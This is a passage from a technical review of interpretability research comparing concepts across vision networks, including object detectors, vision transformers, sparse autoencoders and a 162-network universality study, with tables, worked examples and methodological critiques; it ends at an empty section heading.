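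Masks avoid the problem of incompatible coordinates because they all use the image's coordinates. But they show only where a direction is active. The masks for a skin direction and a round-shape direction would both cover a face, so they would overlap heavily even though the concepts differ.

On CelebA, Mikriukov and colleagues inspected the masks and overlaps for various layers and picked the three that matched best, one from each detector. In each of these layers, the five directions corresponded to background, upper face, lower face, neck and hair. The table gives the average overlaps reported for these layers.

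| Concept | YOLOv5s and SSD | YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN | SSD and Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.609 | 0.818 | 0.627 |
| Upper face | 0.687 | 0.648 | 0.533 |
| Lower face | 0.656 | 0.491 | 0.389 |
| Neck | 0.507 | 0.732 | 0.481 |
| Hair | 0.494 | 0.524 | 0.483 |
| Highest overlap between different concepts | 0.262 | 0.376 | 0.408 |

Directions with different names overlap by only 0.11 to 0.15 on average, so most of the matches are clear. The exception is the lower face in SSD and Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN's "lower face" overlaps slightly more with SSD's "neck" (0.408) than with SSD's "lower face" (0.389), and SSD's "lower face" overlaps almost as much with Faster R-CNN's "upper face" (0.385). The one-to-one match still gives the best pairing overall, but the boundaries of the lower face seem to differ between these two networks.

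The threshold strongly affects the size of the overlaps. For YOLOv5s and SSD, they change as follows.

| Concept | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper face | 0.687 | 0.617 | 0.403 |
| Lower face | 0.656 | 0.588 | 0.332 |
| Hair | 0.494 | 0.424 | 0.205 |
| Neck | 0.507 | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Background | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.064 |

A higher threshold leaves smaller masks, and the same displacement reduces the overlap of small masks more. Two squares of 6 by 6 cells, displaced by one cell, overlap by 30/42, or 0.71. Two squares of 2 by 2 cells with the same displacement overlap by 2/6, or 0.33. An overlap of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the masks. The pairing of concepts is more dependable, because at all three thresholds each concept's best match is the one with the same name. Mikriukov and colleagues count the two face concepts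 as the most robust because their overlaps fall least.

The results on the COCO pictures were less clear. Mikriukov and colleagues could not interpret all ten directions in each layer, and some had no counterpart in the other detectors. After inspecting the most similar pairs, they name only legs, head and background as concepts found in all three detectors. They attribute the difference to the variety of the pictures, since a photograph of a seated person may not show any legs, and they recommend uniform test pictures such as CelebA's.

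### What faces in fixed places can hide

CelebA's uniform images are convenient, but they make it a weak test. The faces are roughly the same size and in the same place, with hair at the top and the neck at the bottom. Convolutional networks can encode absolute position, so two directions could overlap in every picture because each marks a fixed area of the frame.

A simple control would compare YOLOv5s's mask for one person with SSD's mask for a different person. If the overlap for "lower face" stayed near 0.656, it would come from the layout that all the portraits share. If it dropped, the masks would be following the individual face. The COCO pictures partly serve as such a control because people appear in varied places in them, and the number of named matches there falls from five to three.

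The grids are also coarse. YOLOv5s's best-matching layer has one cell for every 32 by 32 pixels of its input, so a CelebA picture at its original size of 178 by 218 pixels would fill only about 6 by 7 cells. Dividing so few cells among five directions leaves little room for two networks' masks to differ. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that the masks have low and unequal resolution. They also consider the dependence on a threshold a weakness and suggest comparing the heatmaps directly.

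Choosing the layers by inspection raises the overlaps further. With eleven candidate layers in each of two networks, there are 121 pairs to choose from, and the best pair will have a high overlap partly by luck. This affects the claim that the networks share concepts more than the claim about depth, because the layers were chosen for how well they matched and not for their position.

### Correlated scores

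The second measure starts from chosen concepts and compares how strongly two layers respond to them across many pictures. For each concept, Mikriukov and colleagues computed one pooled CAV in each layer. They then took the cosine similarity between the CAV and each test picture's activation. This gave one list of scores per layer, and they calculated the correlation between the two lists.

Suppose five pictures have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for "legs" in one layer, and 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 in the other. The averages are 0.3 and 0.38. Subtract each list's average from its scores, multiply the matching differences and add them up, which gives 0.1. The squared differences add up to 0.1 in the first list and 0.108 in the second, so the correlation is

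0.1 / √(0.1 × 0.108) = 0.96

The two layers rank the pictures almost identically, although their scores differ. The layers' similarity is this correlation averaged over all the concepts tested.

For COCO, the concepts were legs, head and torso, with one to five cut-outs per example, as in the stability study described earlier. For CelebA, they were hair, upper face, lower face and neck, with one cut-out per example. Mikriukov and colleagues scored 200 randomly chosen COCO pictures.

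Mikriukov and colleagues show the results as heatmaps, with one network's layers along each side and darker cells for more similar layers. The most detailed heatmap compares 21 convolutional layers of SSD with 55 of YOLOv5s. Its diagonal is darker than the rest, so a layer of SSD tends to resemble the layers of YOLOv5s at about the same relative depth. This is the main evidence for the depth claim. They conclude that comparing whole networks requires only a few evenly spaced layers from each.

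The face concepts gave higher similarities than the body parts and were clear over a wider range of layers. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to the face concepts' lower level of abstraction. But the two sets of example pictures also differ in size and in the number of cut-outs, so abstraction isn't the only possible reason.

A dark diagonal is weaker evidence about concepts than it appears, for three reasons that Mikriukov and colleagues don't discuss. One is that averaging hides differences between concepts. If the correlations for legs, head and torso are 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the similarity is 0.6, the same as for three correlations of 0.6. The claim is that each concept has a characteristic depth, but the heatmaps show only the layers' average similarity across all the concepts.

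The cosines from two networks can also correlate for reasons unrelated to the concept. The cosine is divided by the length of the activation, so it falls when anything else in the picture makes the activation longer. Suppose a CAV is (1, 0) and three pictures have the activations (1, 0.5), (1, 1) and (1, 2), where the second number measures clutter. The amount of the concept is the same in all three, but the cosines are 0.89, 0.71 and 0.45. If a second network responds to clutter in the same way, the two sets of cosines correlate perfectly, but the correlation gives no information about the concept.

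Finally, the comparison does not include correlations between different concepts. The mask experiment showed that "neck" overlapped more with "neck" than with "hair". The equivalent here would be to correlate the scores for "legs" in YOLOv5s with those for "torso" in SSD. Pictures with a large person in them may score high for both, and if this correlation were nearly as high as the one for "legs" in both detectors, the measure would mostly be detecting people.

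### Where the matching layers lie

The mask experiment offers a separate test of the depth claim, although Mikriukov and colleagues don't use it that way. Their heatmaps use eleven layers of each network, numbered 0 to 10, which they describe as evenly spread over the backbone. If matching layers have the same relative depth, their numbers should be similar.

The three detectors represent the same concepts at different depths. On CelebA, the best-matching layers are at position 3 in YOLOv5s, between positions 5 and 6 in SSD, and at position 9 in Faster R-CNN. On COCO, the layers compared are at positions 4, 6 and 9, respectively. By this count, the CelebA concepts appear a third of the way through YOLOv5s and near the end of Faster R-CNN.

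Two pairs of layers that Mikriukov and colleagues show as poor matches are closer together in the list than the well-matched layers of YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, which are six positions apart. In one pair, several directions have two possible counterparts, and the layers are between four and five positions apart. In the other, one of SSD's directions has no counterpart, with a highest overlap of 0.057, and the layers are two to three positions apart.

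Much of this discrepancy arises because the list continues past the backbone in two of the networks but stops at the end of the backbone in the third. Ultralytics' configuration file for YOLOv5 assigns blocks 0 to 9 to the backbone. The later blocks combine features from different depths and prepare the detections, and positions 6 to 10 in the list are among these later blocks. For SSD, PyTorch's code shows that VGG's last convolution is at position 6 in the list and that positions 7 to 10 are layers SSD adds. The code also stores these added layers under the name "backbone", which may explain why the list includes them. Faster R-CNN also has layers after its backbone, but the list includes none of them.

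Leaving out the later layers of YOLOv5s and SSD changes the results considerably. The table compares three ways of measuring a layer's depth. The first divides the layer's position in the list by 10. The second uses the same list but ends it at the last backbone layer. The third counts every stage of the backbone, including those before the list begins: ten blocks in YOLOv5s, 13 convolutions in SSD and 17 blocks in Faster R-CNN.

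| Pictures | Way of counting | YOLOv5s | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Full list | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| | List without later layers | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| | Whole backbone | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| COCO | Full list | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| | List without later layers | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| | Whole backbone | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

When layers are counted over the whole backbone, all the matching ones lie in or at the edge of its last fifth. Where YOLOv5s's backbone ends depends on the definition. Ultralytics describes block 9 as part of the "neck" that follows the backbone. Under that definition, the values for YOLOv5s become 0.89 and 1.00, which are even closer to those for SSD.

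The recount also explains how the diagonal between SSD and YOLOv5s could appear although their positions in the list differ. Including the later layers, YOLOv5s has 18 blocks with trained weights before its final detection step, and the CelebA match is in the eighth, at a relative depth of 0.44. SSD has 23 convolutions, and its match is the twelfth, at 0.52. These depths agree fairly well with or without the later layers, as long as both networks are counted the same way. Faster R-CNN fits only if the later layers are left out, because the list has none for it.

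Mikriukov and colleagues' stability study of the same detectors found a broadly similar pattern. The layers where pooled CAVs for body parts were most stable lie 0.90 of the way through the backbone in YOLOv5s, 0.77 in SSD and 0.82 in Faster R-CNN. This is a partly independent check, because the study tested a different selection of layers and measured how well each network's vectors worked, without comparing the networks' masks or scores. In SSD, the probes also became less accurate after the backbone, with the average F1 score falling from 0.962 in the sixth of the ten tested layers to 0.846 in the eighth.

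The list of layers contradicts the depth claim, but a consistent count supports a moderate version of it. The count also rules out the alternative that a concept takes a fixed number of layers to compute, because SSD's CelebA match is 12 convolutions from the input, while Faster R-CNN's is inside the sixteenth block, and most of these blocks contain several convolutions.

The recount can't show that different concepts have different characteristic depths, because all the concepts apart from the background are parts of faces or bodies, which convolutional networks generally represent late. In the stability study, Mikriukov and colleagues left out the shallowest layers for this reason. If object parts are easiest to detect near the end of every network's backbone, any two networks will match there, even if they differ on other concepts. A stricter test would add colours and textures and check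 whether they peak early in all three networks while heads and legs peak late.

The choice of candidate layers also limits the possible matches. In YOLOv5s, the candidates start halfway through the backbone, so no layer at a relative depth below 0.50 could be matched. They start at 0.23 in SSD and 0.35 in Faster R-CNN.

### Two regions in MobileNetV3

Faster R-CNN's heatmaps against the other two detectors have two dark regions, one from position 0 to 3 and another from 5 to 8, instead of a simple diagonal. Mikriukov and colleagues interpret this to mean that the same information is present at the beginning and in the middle of the network. They attribute it to the backbone's inverted residual blocks, which they think carry the concepts through the network more effectively. In the slides for their workshop talk, they list the pattern as a sign that backbones differ in how they handle concepts.

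"Beginning" and "middle" refer to the list. In the backbone, the first region runs from 0.35 to 0.59 and the second from 0.71 to 0.88. The layer that did best in the mask comparison, at position 9, lies just outside both regions, so the two measures differ slightly on which part of Faster R-CNN most resembles the other detectors.

If a network really holds the same concepts in two separate regions, those concepts have no single depth, and the depth claim needs an exception for one of the three networks that support it. The accuracies from the stability study partly fit this pattern. The average F1 score for body parts was 0.809 in block 8, 0.724 in block 10, which is the gap between the two regions, and 0.888 in block 11. The dip is uncertain, though, because there were only 20 test pictures per concept.

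The gap may also come from where the researchers measured the activations. The layer names refer to a convolution inside each block. The network then adds that convolution's output to a copy of the input that bypasses the block. Block 10 might add little about heads and legs while the bypass carries everything earlier blocks computed about them. Measuring the sum after each block would show whether the concepts ever disappear from the network's activations.

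It is hard to test with these networks whether inverted residual blocks are the explanation, because Faster R-CNN is both the only one that uses them and the only two-stage detector. Either difference, or something about its training, could be responsible. EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier in the stability study, also uses inverted residual blocks, and its F1 score rose steadily from 0.377 in the first of seven layers to 0.986 in the sixth. This is some evidence against the explanation, but the concepts there were stripes, zigzags and dots, and seven layers may be too few to reveal a gap.

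Mikriukov and colleagues add that similarity declines less in Faster R-CNN's deep layers than in those of SSD and YOLOv5s. The uneven list matters here too, because position 10 is the end of the backbone in Faster R-CNN but far beyond it in the other two. In YOLOv5s, the block at position 7 receives the output of block 4 directly, alongside features that have passed through the whole backbone, so the order of the blocks no longer corresponds to a steady increase in depth.

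### How far three networks can carry the claim

Mikriukov and colleagues note, among other limits, that their method depends on good example pictures and requires a person to check every vector by eye. They also tested only convolutional networks on one task, and they propose extending the method to transformers and to tasks other than object detection.

The choice of concepts favours YOLOv5s, which the paper doesn't mention as a limitation. As in the stability study, all the cut-outs for the correlation measure came from that network, with the four face concepts taken from block 7 and the body parts from blocks 8 to 10. The comparison therefore shows how far SSD and Faster R-CNN share concepts that stand out in YOLOv5s, but it would miss any concept that SSD learned and YOLOv5s didn't. Repeating the extraction with SSD and Faster R-CNN as the source would show whether the diagonal depends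 on this choice. The mask experiment doesn't have this bias, because ICE ran separately in each network.

There is also no comparison with untrained networks. Even with random weights, each layer of a convolutional network combines a larger area of the picture than the layer before it. Shallow layers of two untrained networks would therefore tend to resemble each other more than a shallow layer resembles a deep one, so a diagonal could appear without any learning. Untrained networks would also divide portraits into similar regions, because hair, skin and background differ in colour and brightness. The relevant measure is how much training darkens the diagonal and increases the overlaps.

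The comparison also lacks an upper reference point. Mikriukov and colleagues used only one trained copy of each detector, so nobody knows what overlap to expect between two copies of YOLOv5s trained from different random starting weights. The overlap of 0.687 between YOLOv5s and SSD for "upper face" would mean that the architecture makes no difference if two such copies overlapped by 0.65, but it would point to a substantial difference between the designs if they overlapped by 0.95.

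Training all three detectors on COCO was a sensible way to isolate the effect of architecture, but it limits how broadly "regardless of the architecture" applies. The detectors saw the same photographs and learned to draw boxes around the same people, and recognizing heads and legs helps with that task whatever the architecture. The shared concepts could come from the data and the task, and a network with the same architecture trained on other pictures might not have them.

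## Shared and unshared concepts in other vision networks

Mikriukov and colleagues compared three convolutional detectors trained on the same photographs, using methods better suited to finding matches than differences. Other studies cover many more networks, including vision transformers, and some use methods that can reveal concepts that one network has and another lacks. These studies find many concepts shared across architectures, but they also find concepts that only some networks learn, and these differences seem to depend at least as much on training as on architecture.

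### Predicting one network's concepts from another's

In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona test, one concept at a time, whether a linear function of one network's activations predicts how strongly another network responds to the concept. This is the third criterion of sameness listed earlier. They compare ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on the class "barbell" as follows.

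1. Collect pictures that ResNet-50 classifies as barbells and cut each one into 16 patches.
2. Run the patches through ResNet-50 and factorise the activations of its second-to-last layer into ten directions, much as ICE does. This gives the strength of each direction in each patch.
3. Run the same patches through ViT-S and fit a regression that predicts those strengths from ViT-S's activations. A penalty sets most of the regression's weights to zero, so it relies on few neurons.
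4. On new pictures, compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual strengths. This is the concept's similarity score.

They then swap the networks and repeat the procedure. The regression can draw on all of ViT-S's activations, not only ten directions extracted from them. If one network's factorisation combines a dog's ears and snout in one direction and the other's separates them, the regression can add the two parts together, whereas matching individual directions would give a low score.

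A low score may not matter, because the prediction could fail only on patches where the concept hardly affects the classification. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore replace a concept's actual strengths with the predicted ones, rebuild ResNet-50's activations from them, and classify the result with ResNet-50's last layer. Suppose a patch contains "hands on a bar" with strength 2 and "weight plates" with strength 1, and the barbell score is three times the first plus the second, or 7. If the strength predicted from ViT-S's activations is only 0.5 for the hands, the score drops to 2.5. As a baseline, they repeat the replacement with strengths predicted from ResNet-50's own activations. Across the networks they tested, replacing the strengths of less similar concepts changed the rebuilt activations more, but it changed the class scores only when the concept was important to the decision.

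To check that the method can detect a concept that one network has and another lacks, they trained two ResNet-18 networks from scratch on photographs of birds, some with a small pink square pasted in. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of a duck called the common eider, so it helped to identify the species. For the second, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it carried no information about the species. The first network developed a concept for the pink square, and the similarity score for predicting that concept from the second network was about 0. Two other eider concepts, for the black and white plumage and the water in the background, still had very high scores. This is a good control, although a concept that one network has learned to ignore is an easy difference to find.

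Kondapaneni and colleagues then compared four pairs of networks: ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, ViT-S with the larger ViT-L, ResNet-50 with ViT-S, and DINO with MAE. DINO and MAE are vision transformers of the same size that first learned without labels. DINO learned to give consistent outputs for different views of the same picture, and MAE learned to fill in missing pixels. In all four comparisons, most concepts scored above about 0.6.

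A correlation of 0.6 is only moderate agreement. The prediction can account for roughly 36% (0.6 squared) of the variation in a concept's strength, so almost two thirds may be unexplained. The method causes part of this shortfall, since even a network's own activations don't predict its concepts perfectly, but predictions within a network scored much higher than predictions between networks.

Some concepts fell well below 0.6 and still mattered to the decision. One ResNet-50 concept for barbells responded mainly to hands and arms lifting them. Predictions of this concept from ViT-S were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures with hands, people or squat racks. Kondapaneni and colleagues take this as a sign that ViT-S has no feature for hands lifting weights. ViT-S also had a concept for mixed fruit that included strawberries, and ResNet-50's activations could not reproduce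 it.

The barbell result supports a conclusion only about ViT-S's class token, an extra vector from which the transformer computes its final answer, because the regression used no other vectors. ViT-S could represent hands on a bar in its patch vectors or in an earlier layer, and discard the information once it has enough evidence for "barbell". Linear probes trained in every layer to distinguish images of people lifting barbells from images of barbells lying on the floor would show whether the whole network lacks the concept or only the class token does.

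This is also the only one of the four pairs that compares a convolutional network with a transformer. The two networks also differ in training data, since the study's ViT-S was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset than the one ResNet-50 was trained on. Either difference could explain the unshared concepts.

### The same architecture trained again

These scores need the reference point that the detector comparison lacked, which is the similarity between two copies of one architecture trained from different random starting weights. The starting weights, and usually the order of the training pictures, depend on a number called the random seed. If the training pictures and the task stay the same, then

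effect of architecture = similarity between two copies of one architecture − similarity between different architectures

Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-18 on the bird photographs with different seeds and found that their concepts were highly similar. The researchers then kept the architecture and changed the training pictures. Leaving out 169 classes of water birds produced slightly more dissimilar concepts, and adding photographs of cars produced clearly more. The network trained on cars as well as birds had a concept for the racing stripe on a Shelby Mustang that the bird network couldn't reproduce. The largest difference came from a network trained on ImageNet before the bird photographs. Training data alone can therefore produce concepts that two networks with the same architecture don't share.

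They also varied the seed for DINO and MAE. Two DINO networks had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 between DINO and MAE. But both DINO networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the seed for the final training on birds. Two DINO networks trained separately from the start would probably have a similarity below 0.89, so the gap of 0.09 may overstate the effect of the training method.

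There is no such baseline for ResNet-50 and ViT-S, so a typical score above 0.6 shows that many concepts partly carry over, but not how much the change of architecture lowered the score.

### One dictionary for three networks

Ten directions per class give only a coarse inventory of what a network represents. A sparse autoencoder can find thousands. It is a small network that learns to copy another network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation a into a long list z of strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the list:

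z = TopK(W(a − b))

â = zD

TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero. The rows of D are directions in the feature space, and together they form the dictionary. The dictionary can have more directions than the layer has neurons, but the decoder can use only K of them for each input. Training therefore favours directions that each represent something recurring in the data, such as a colour or an animal's face.

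Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one list of strengths for three networks. The networks were DinoV2, a successor to DINO, SigLIP, which learned from images with captions, and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same 6,144 entries in the list. Each training step picks one network at random, encodes its activations, and uses the resulting strengths Z to rebuild the activations of all three. The loss adds up the errors:

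loss = |A₁ − ZD₁| + |A₂ − ZD₂| + |A₃ − ZD₃|

If SigLIP's encoder uses entry 500 for dog faces, the loss is lower when DinoV2's decoder turns entry 500 into DinoV2's activation for dog faces. Training therefore pushes each entry to have the same meaning in all three networks.

The shared entries include yellow and blue, birds against the sky, thin wiry objects, bolts, and dogs' faces excluding the eyes. Thasarathan and colleagues counted the shared entries by measuring how evenly each entry's activity was spread over the networks. This measure, called firing entropy, is 1 if an entry is active equally often in all three networks and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 entries, about one in six, scored 1. A second group clustered around 0.6. An entry that is active equally often in two networks and never in the third would score log 2/log 3, or 0.63, so this group probably consists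 largely of concepts that two of the networks share. Few entries belonged to a single network.

Being active equally often is a weak form of sharing, because the patches can differ between networks. An entry that is active on 500 patches in each network has an entropy of 1 even if the patches are different. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also calculated how often an entry that is active in one network is active in all three for the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important entries, this happened 50 to 80% of the time. The overall proportions were lower, at 34.4% for SigLIP, 32.6% for the ImageNet transformer and 26.6% for DinoV2. The count of 1,000 therefore overstates how many concepts all three networks detect in the same places.

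They also report that entries active in all three networks at once more often contribute more to rebuilding the activations, with a correlation of 0.63. They conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. But both quantities tend to be higher for entries that are active more often overall, so a common colour will score high on both even if it is no more widely shared than a rare object. Using the proportion of an entry's activity that is joint, instead of the number of times it is jointly active, would remove much of this effect.

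The training method favours shared concepts, since an entry that helps to rebuild three networks reduces the loss more than one that helps with a single network. To see how much this matters, Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each network and matched its directions with those of the shared dictionary. Only 38% of the ImageNet transformer's directions, 26% of DinoV2's and 23% of SigLIP's had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suggest that joint training uncovers concepts that separate training may miss. But any two autoencoders trained on the same network might differ this much. Training a second ordinary autoencoder on each network with a new seed would distinguish these explanations.

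Despite the bias towards sharing, a few entries were active only in DinoV2. They responded to lines converging in the distance, tilted scenes, and the corners and top faces of box-shaped objects. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these entries to DinoV2's training, which rewards consistency between different views of the same picture. All three networks are vision transformers, so the differences are more likely to come from training than from the basic design.

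### Four ways to train one architecture

*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2024) compared four vision transformers of the same size: CLIP, DINO, MAE and one trained to classify ImageNet pictures. CLIP's training data also differed, since it learned from pictures and captions collected from the web.

They treat each dense cluster of patch vectors as a concept, whatever its shape, rather than assuming that a concept is a direction. To find the clusters in each layer, they first compress the vectors with a method that tries to keep neighbours together. To compare two networks, they check whether each pair of patches is grouped together in both or kept apart in both. Suppose one network groups four patches as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Both put patches 1 and 2 together and keep patch 4 apart from 1 and 2, but they differ on the other three pairs, so their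 agreement is 3/6, or 0.5. The actual measure also allows a patch to belong to a cluster to some degree.

The four networks' concepts were more similar in the first half of their layers than in the second. DINO and MAE, the two trained without labels or captions, were more similar to each other than to the other two. In the sixth layer, both had concepts for blurriness and zebra stripes, while the least similar concept pairs included various fine textures and a concept for fountains and fog. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that networks learn similar basic features first and then specialise in what their training task requires.

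Kondapaneni and colleagues found a similar pattern using directions instead of clusters. In all four of their pairs, similarity was highest in the early layers and declined with depth, then rose slightly near the end.

Some of the decline in *Beyond Scalars* may come from the clustering. When Vielhaben and colleagues ran their method twice on the same network, the two results agreed less in later layers, levelling off at about 0.84 for most networks. Two networks can't be expected to agree better than one network does with itself. The scale is also hard to interpret because, when there are many clusters, most pairs of patches fall in different ones. For example, two unrelated groupings into ten equal clusters would agree on 0.1² + 0.9², or 82%, of the pairs. The graded measure has a different chance level, but interpreting it also requires a comparison with unrelated groupings.

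They also report that networks trained with more supervision organised concepts less meaningfully in their late layers. CLIP, DINO and MAE kept dog breeds close together, while the network trained on class labels scattered related concepts more widely. Pushing similar breeds apart may help that network, since it has to distinguish them. But the compression distorted distances most in that network's late layers, and they judged how organised the concepts were partly by looking at maps of the clusters. The link to supervision is only suggestive, because four networks are too few to establish a trend.

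### Concepts that recur across 162 networks

The largest comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), covers 162 networks, of which 99 are convolutional and 51 are transformers. They include YOLOv5s and image classifiers from the VGG and MobileNetV3 families, which supplied the backbones of the other detectors.

Each network received the same 22,248 pictures, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. Mahner and colleagues used the activations of the second-to-last layer to calculate how similar every picture is to every other. They then factorised this table of similarities S into 50 dimensions without negative values:

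S ≈ WWᵀ

Each column of W is one dimension and lists how strongly every picture belongs to it. One dimension might have high values for pictures of animals and another for red things. Because all networks' dimensions have values for the same pictures, these values can be compared directly across networks.

To measure recurrence, Mahner and colleagues match the 50 dimensions of one network one-to-one with those of another and take the squared cosine similarity of each pair. A dimension's universality is its average squared similarity over the 161 other networks. The dimensions are lists without negative numbers, so they overlap somewhat by chance. For instance, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have a squared cosine of 0.25. To correct for this, the researchers shuffle the pictures in one network's lists and measure the overlap that remains.

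The 8,100 dimensions scored from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs for the same network gave a ceiling of about 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of that ceiling. These runs appear to have repeated the factorisation without retraining the network, so the true ceiling, which would include the effect of the training seed, is probably lower.

People looked at the most typical pictures for 1,059 of the dimensions and judged what the pictures had in common. They found no recognisable pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the most universal ones reflected a shared kind of object or meaning, sometimes together with a similar appearance. Mahner and colleagues compared dimensions within a layer, so this result is compatible with the finding that networks agree most in their early layers, which mainly encode simple visual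 features. At three earlier depths, the more universal dimensions were again easier to interpret, but they reflected meaning less often the earlier the layer.

Comparisons that use CAVs start from concepts people can name, and nameable dimensions are the most likely to recur across networks. But the dimensions specific to one network contributed just as much to the similarities between pictures as the universal ones did. Two networks can therefore share nearly every concept a researcher thinks to test and still differ in much of what they represent.

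### What predicts recurrence

Mahner and colleagues averaged the universality of each network's dimensions and compared groups of networks that differ mainly in one respect. In the table, ω² estimates the share of the variation between networks that this respect explains, and g is the difference between two groups' means in standard deviations. The p-values are corrected for multiple tests.

| What differs | Networks | What stays the same | Effect | p |
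|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | Classifying ImageNet pictures | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Type of visual task | 23 | ResNet-50 design and pictures | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other training without labels | 10 | ResNet-50 and ImageNet | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| Training with captions, without them, or both | 9 | Vision transformers and pictures | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 | Families of architecture | g = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

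They conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. The confidence interval for architecture's ω² runs from −0.02 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one. The type of task had a strong effect in the one group of networks where it varied widely, though all the networks in that group scored far below the rest of the collection. Within the group, networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise had the fewest.

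Training data can matter too. In a separate set of four networks, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied pictures of objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Enlarging ImageNet made no difference, and seven CLIP networks trained on different web collections had similar scores. The claim that the objective and the data matter little seems to hold for networks trained on broad collections of everyday pictures, but not for networks with narrow training.

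The architecture test checks whether transformers have more or fewer recurring dimensions than convolutional networks, not whether they have the same ones. A dimension that all 99 convolutional networks shared perfectly and no other network had would have a universality of 98/161, or 0.61, which is higher than any score in the study. If a second set of dimensions recurred only among transformers, both groups could have similar average scores without sharing any dimensions. However, when Mahner and colleagues recalculated the scores after leaving out whole families of models, the ranking stayed largely the same (a correlation of 0.83), which makes an extreme split unlikely. A direct test would compare how well a ResNet's dimensions match a transformer's with how well they match another ResNet's.

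### Links to brains and human judgements

Mahner and colleagues used each network's dimensions to predict recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects. Networks with more universal dimensions were better at predicting the recordings (correlation 0.74) and which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out (0.76).

These correlations could partly reflect differences between the networks. For example, a network trained only to remove noise has few universal dimensions and is also likely to be a poor model of how people recognise objects. Mahner and colleagues also made a comparison within each network, which avoids this problem. They split each network's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half. The more universal half had a modest but reliable advantage. It predicted the macaque recordings significantly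 better, and it predicted people's choices with an accuracy of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for the other half and 0.33 for guessing.

Mahner and colleagues also tested nine networks that had received extra training to match human similarity judgements, and universality rose in eight of them. They think networks and brains may converge because both adapt to the same visual world. The training pictures could also cause convergence for a less general reason, since people choose what to photograph and which tasks are useful. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours networks built for tasks people care about.

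### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a stronger form of the idea that successful networks converge. It holds that as networks grow, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, whatever their architecture, objective or training data, and even when one processes images and another text. The name refers to a shared representation of reality towards which they would all converge.

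Gröger, Wen and Brbić dispute the measurements behind this claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They argue that a network's width and depth inflate similarity scores. Width increases the chance similarity seen earlier when CKA was applied to random numbers. Depth can inflate scores when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, because two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to choose from and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Similarity could therefore seem to grow with scale even if the networks aren't converging.

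Their correction is to shuffle the pictures in one network's table of activations many times, so that its rows no longer match the other network's, and recalculate the similarity each time. The shuffled scores show what two unrelated networks of this size would get. A raw score of 0.95 means little if shuffling gives 0.94, while a score of 0.30 is strong evidence if shuffling gives 0.05. According to Mahner and colleagues, the similarity that remains after the correction is mainly in local neighbourhoods. Two networks may both place a husky closest to other sled dogs, but differ in how far they place dogs as a whole from cars or cups.

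Mahner and colleagues cite two other objections. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks with very different internal representations can behave alike. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that representations of different kinds of data, such as images and text, align only when the data share enough information.

The study of 162 networks gives the hypothesis mixed support. It corrected its universality scores for chance by shuffling, and untrained networks scored near zero, so neither chance nor the pictures alone can explain the recurring dimensions. But the hypothesis predicts more convergence in larger and better networks, and universality was unrelated to parameter count (a correlation of 0.08) or ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). This test isn't decisive, because the score compares each network with the whole collection, and large networks could be converging with one another while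 moving away from the smaller ones. Comparing similarity among the largest networks with similarity among the smallest would show whether this is happening.

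## Whether concepts keep their relative depth in transformers and language models

The claim that concepts keep their relative depth can have three strengths.

1. Two networks develop concepts in the same order. If colours become readable before animals in one network, they also do so in the other.
2. Each concept has a similar relative depth in both networks. If "animal" peaks at 0.70 in one, it peaks near 0.70 in the other.
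3. Relative depth alone is enough to match layers. The layer at 0.70 in one network encodes the same things as the layer at 0.70 in the other, so an engineer can pair them without testing any concept.

Concepts can peak in the same order in two networks but at different depths. For example, colours, textures and animals might peak at relative depths of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 in one network and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in another. Similar depths guarantee the same order only for concepts that are far apart. If depths can shift by 0.1 between networks, two concepts at 0.50 and 0.55 can easily swap order. The third claim implies the second for every concept. Mikriukov and colleagues rely on it when they advise comparing networks through a few evenly spaced layers.

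### The order in which concepts appear

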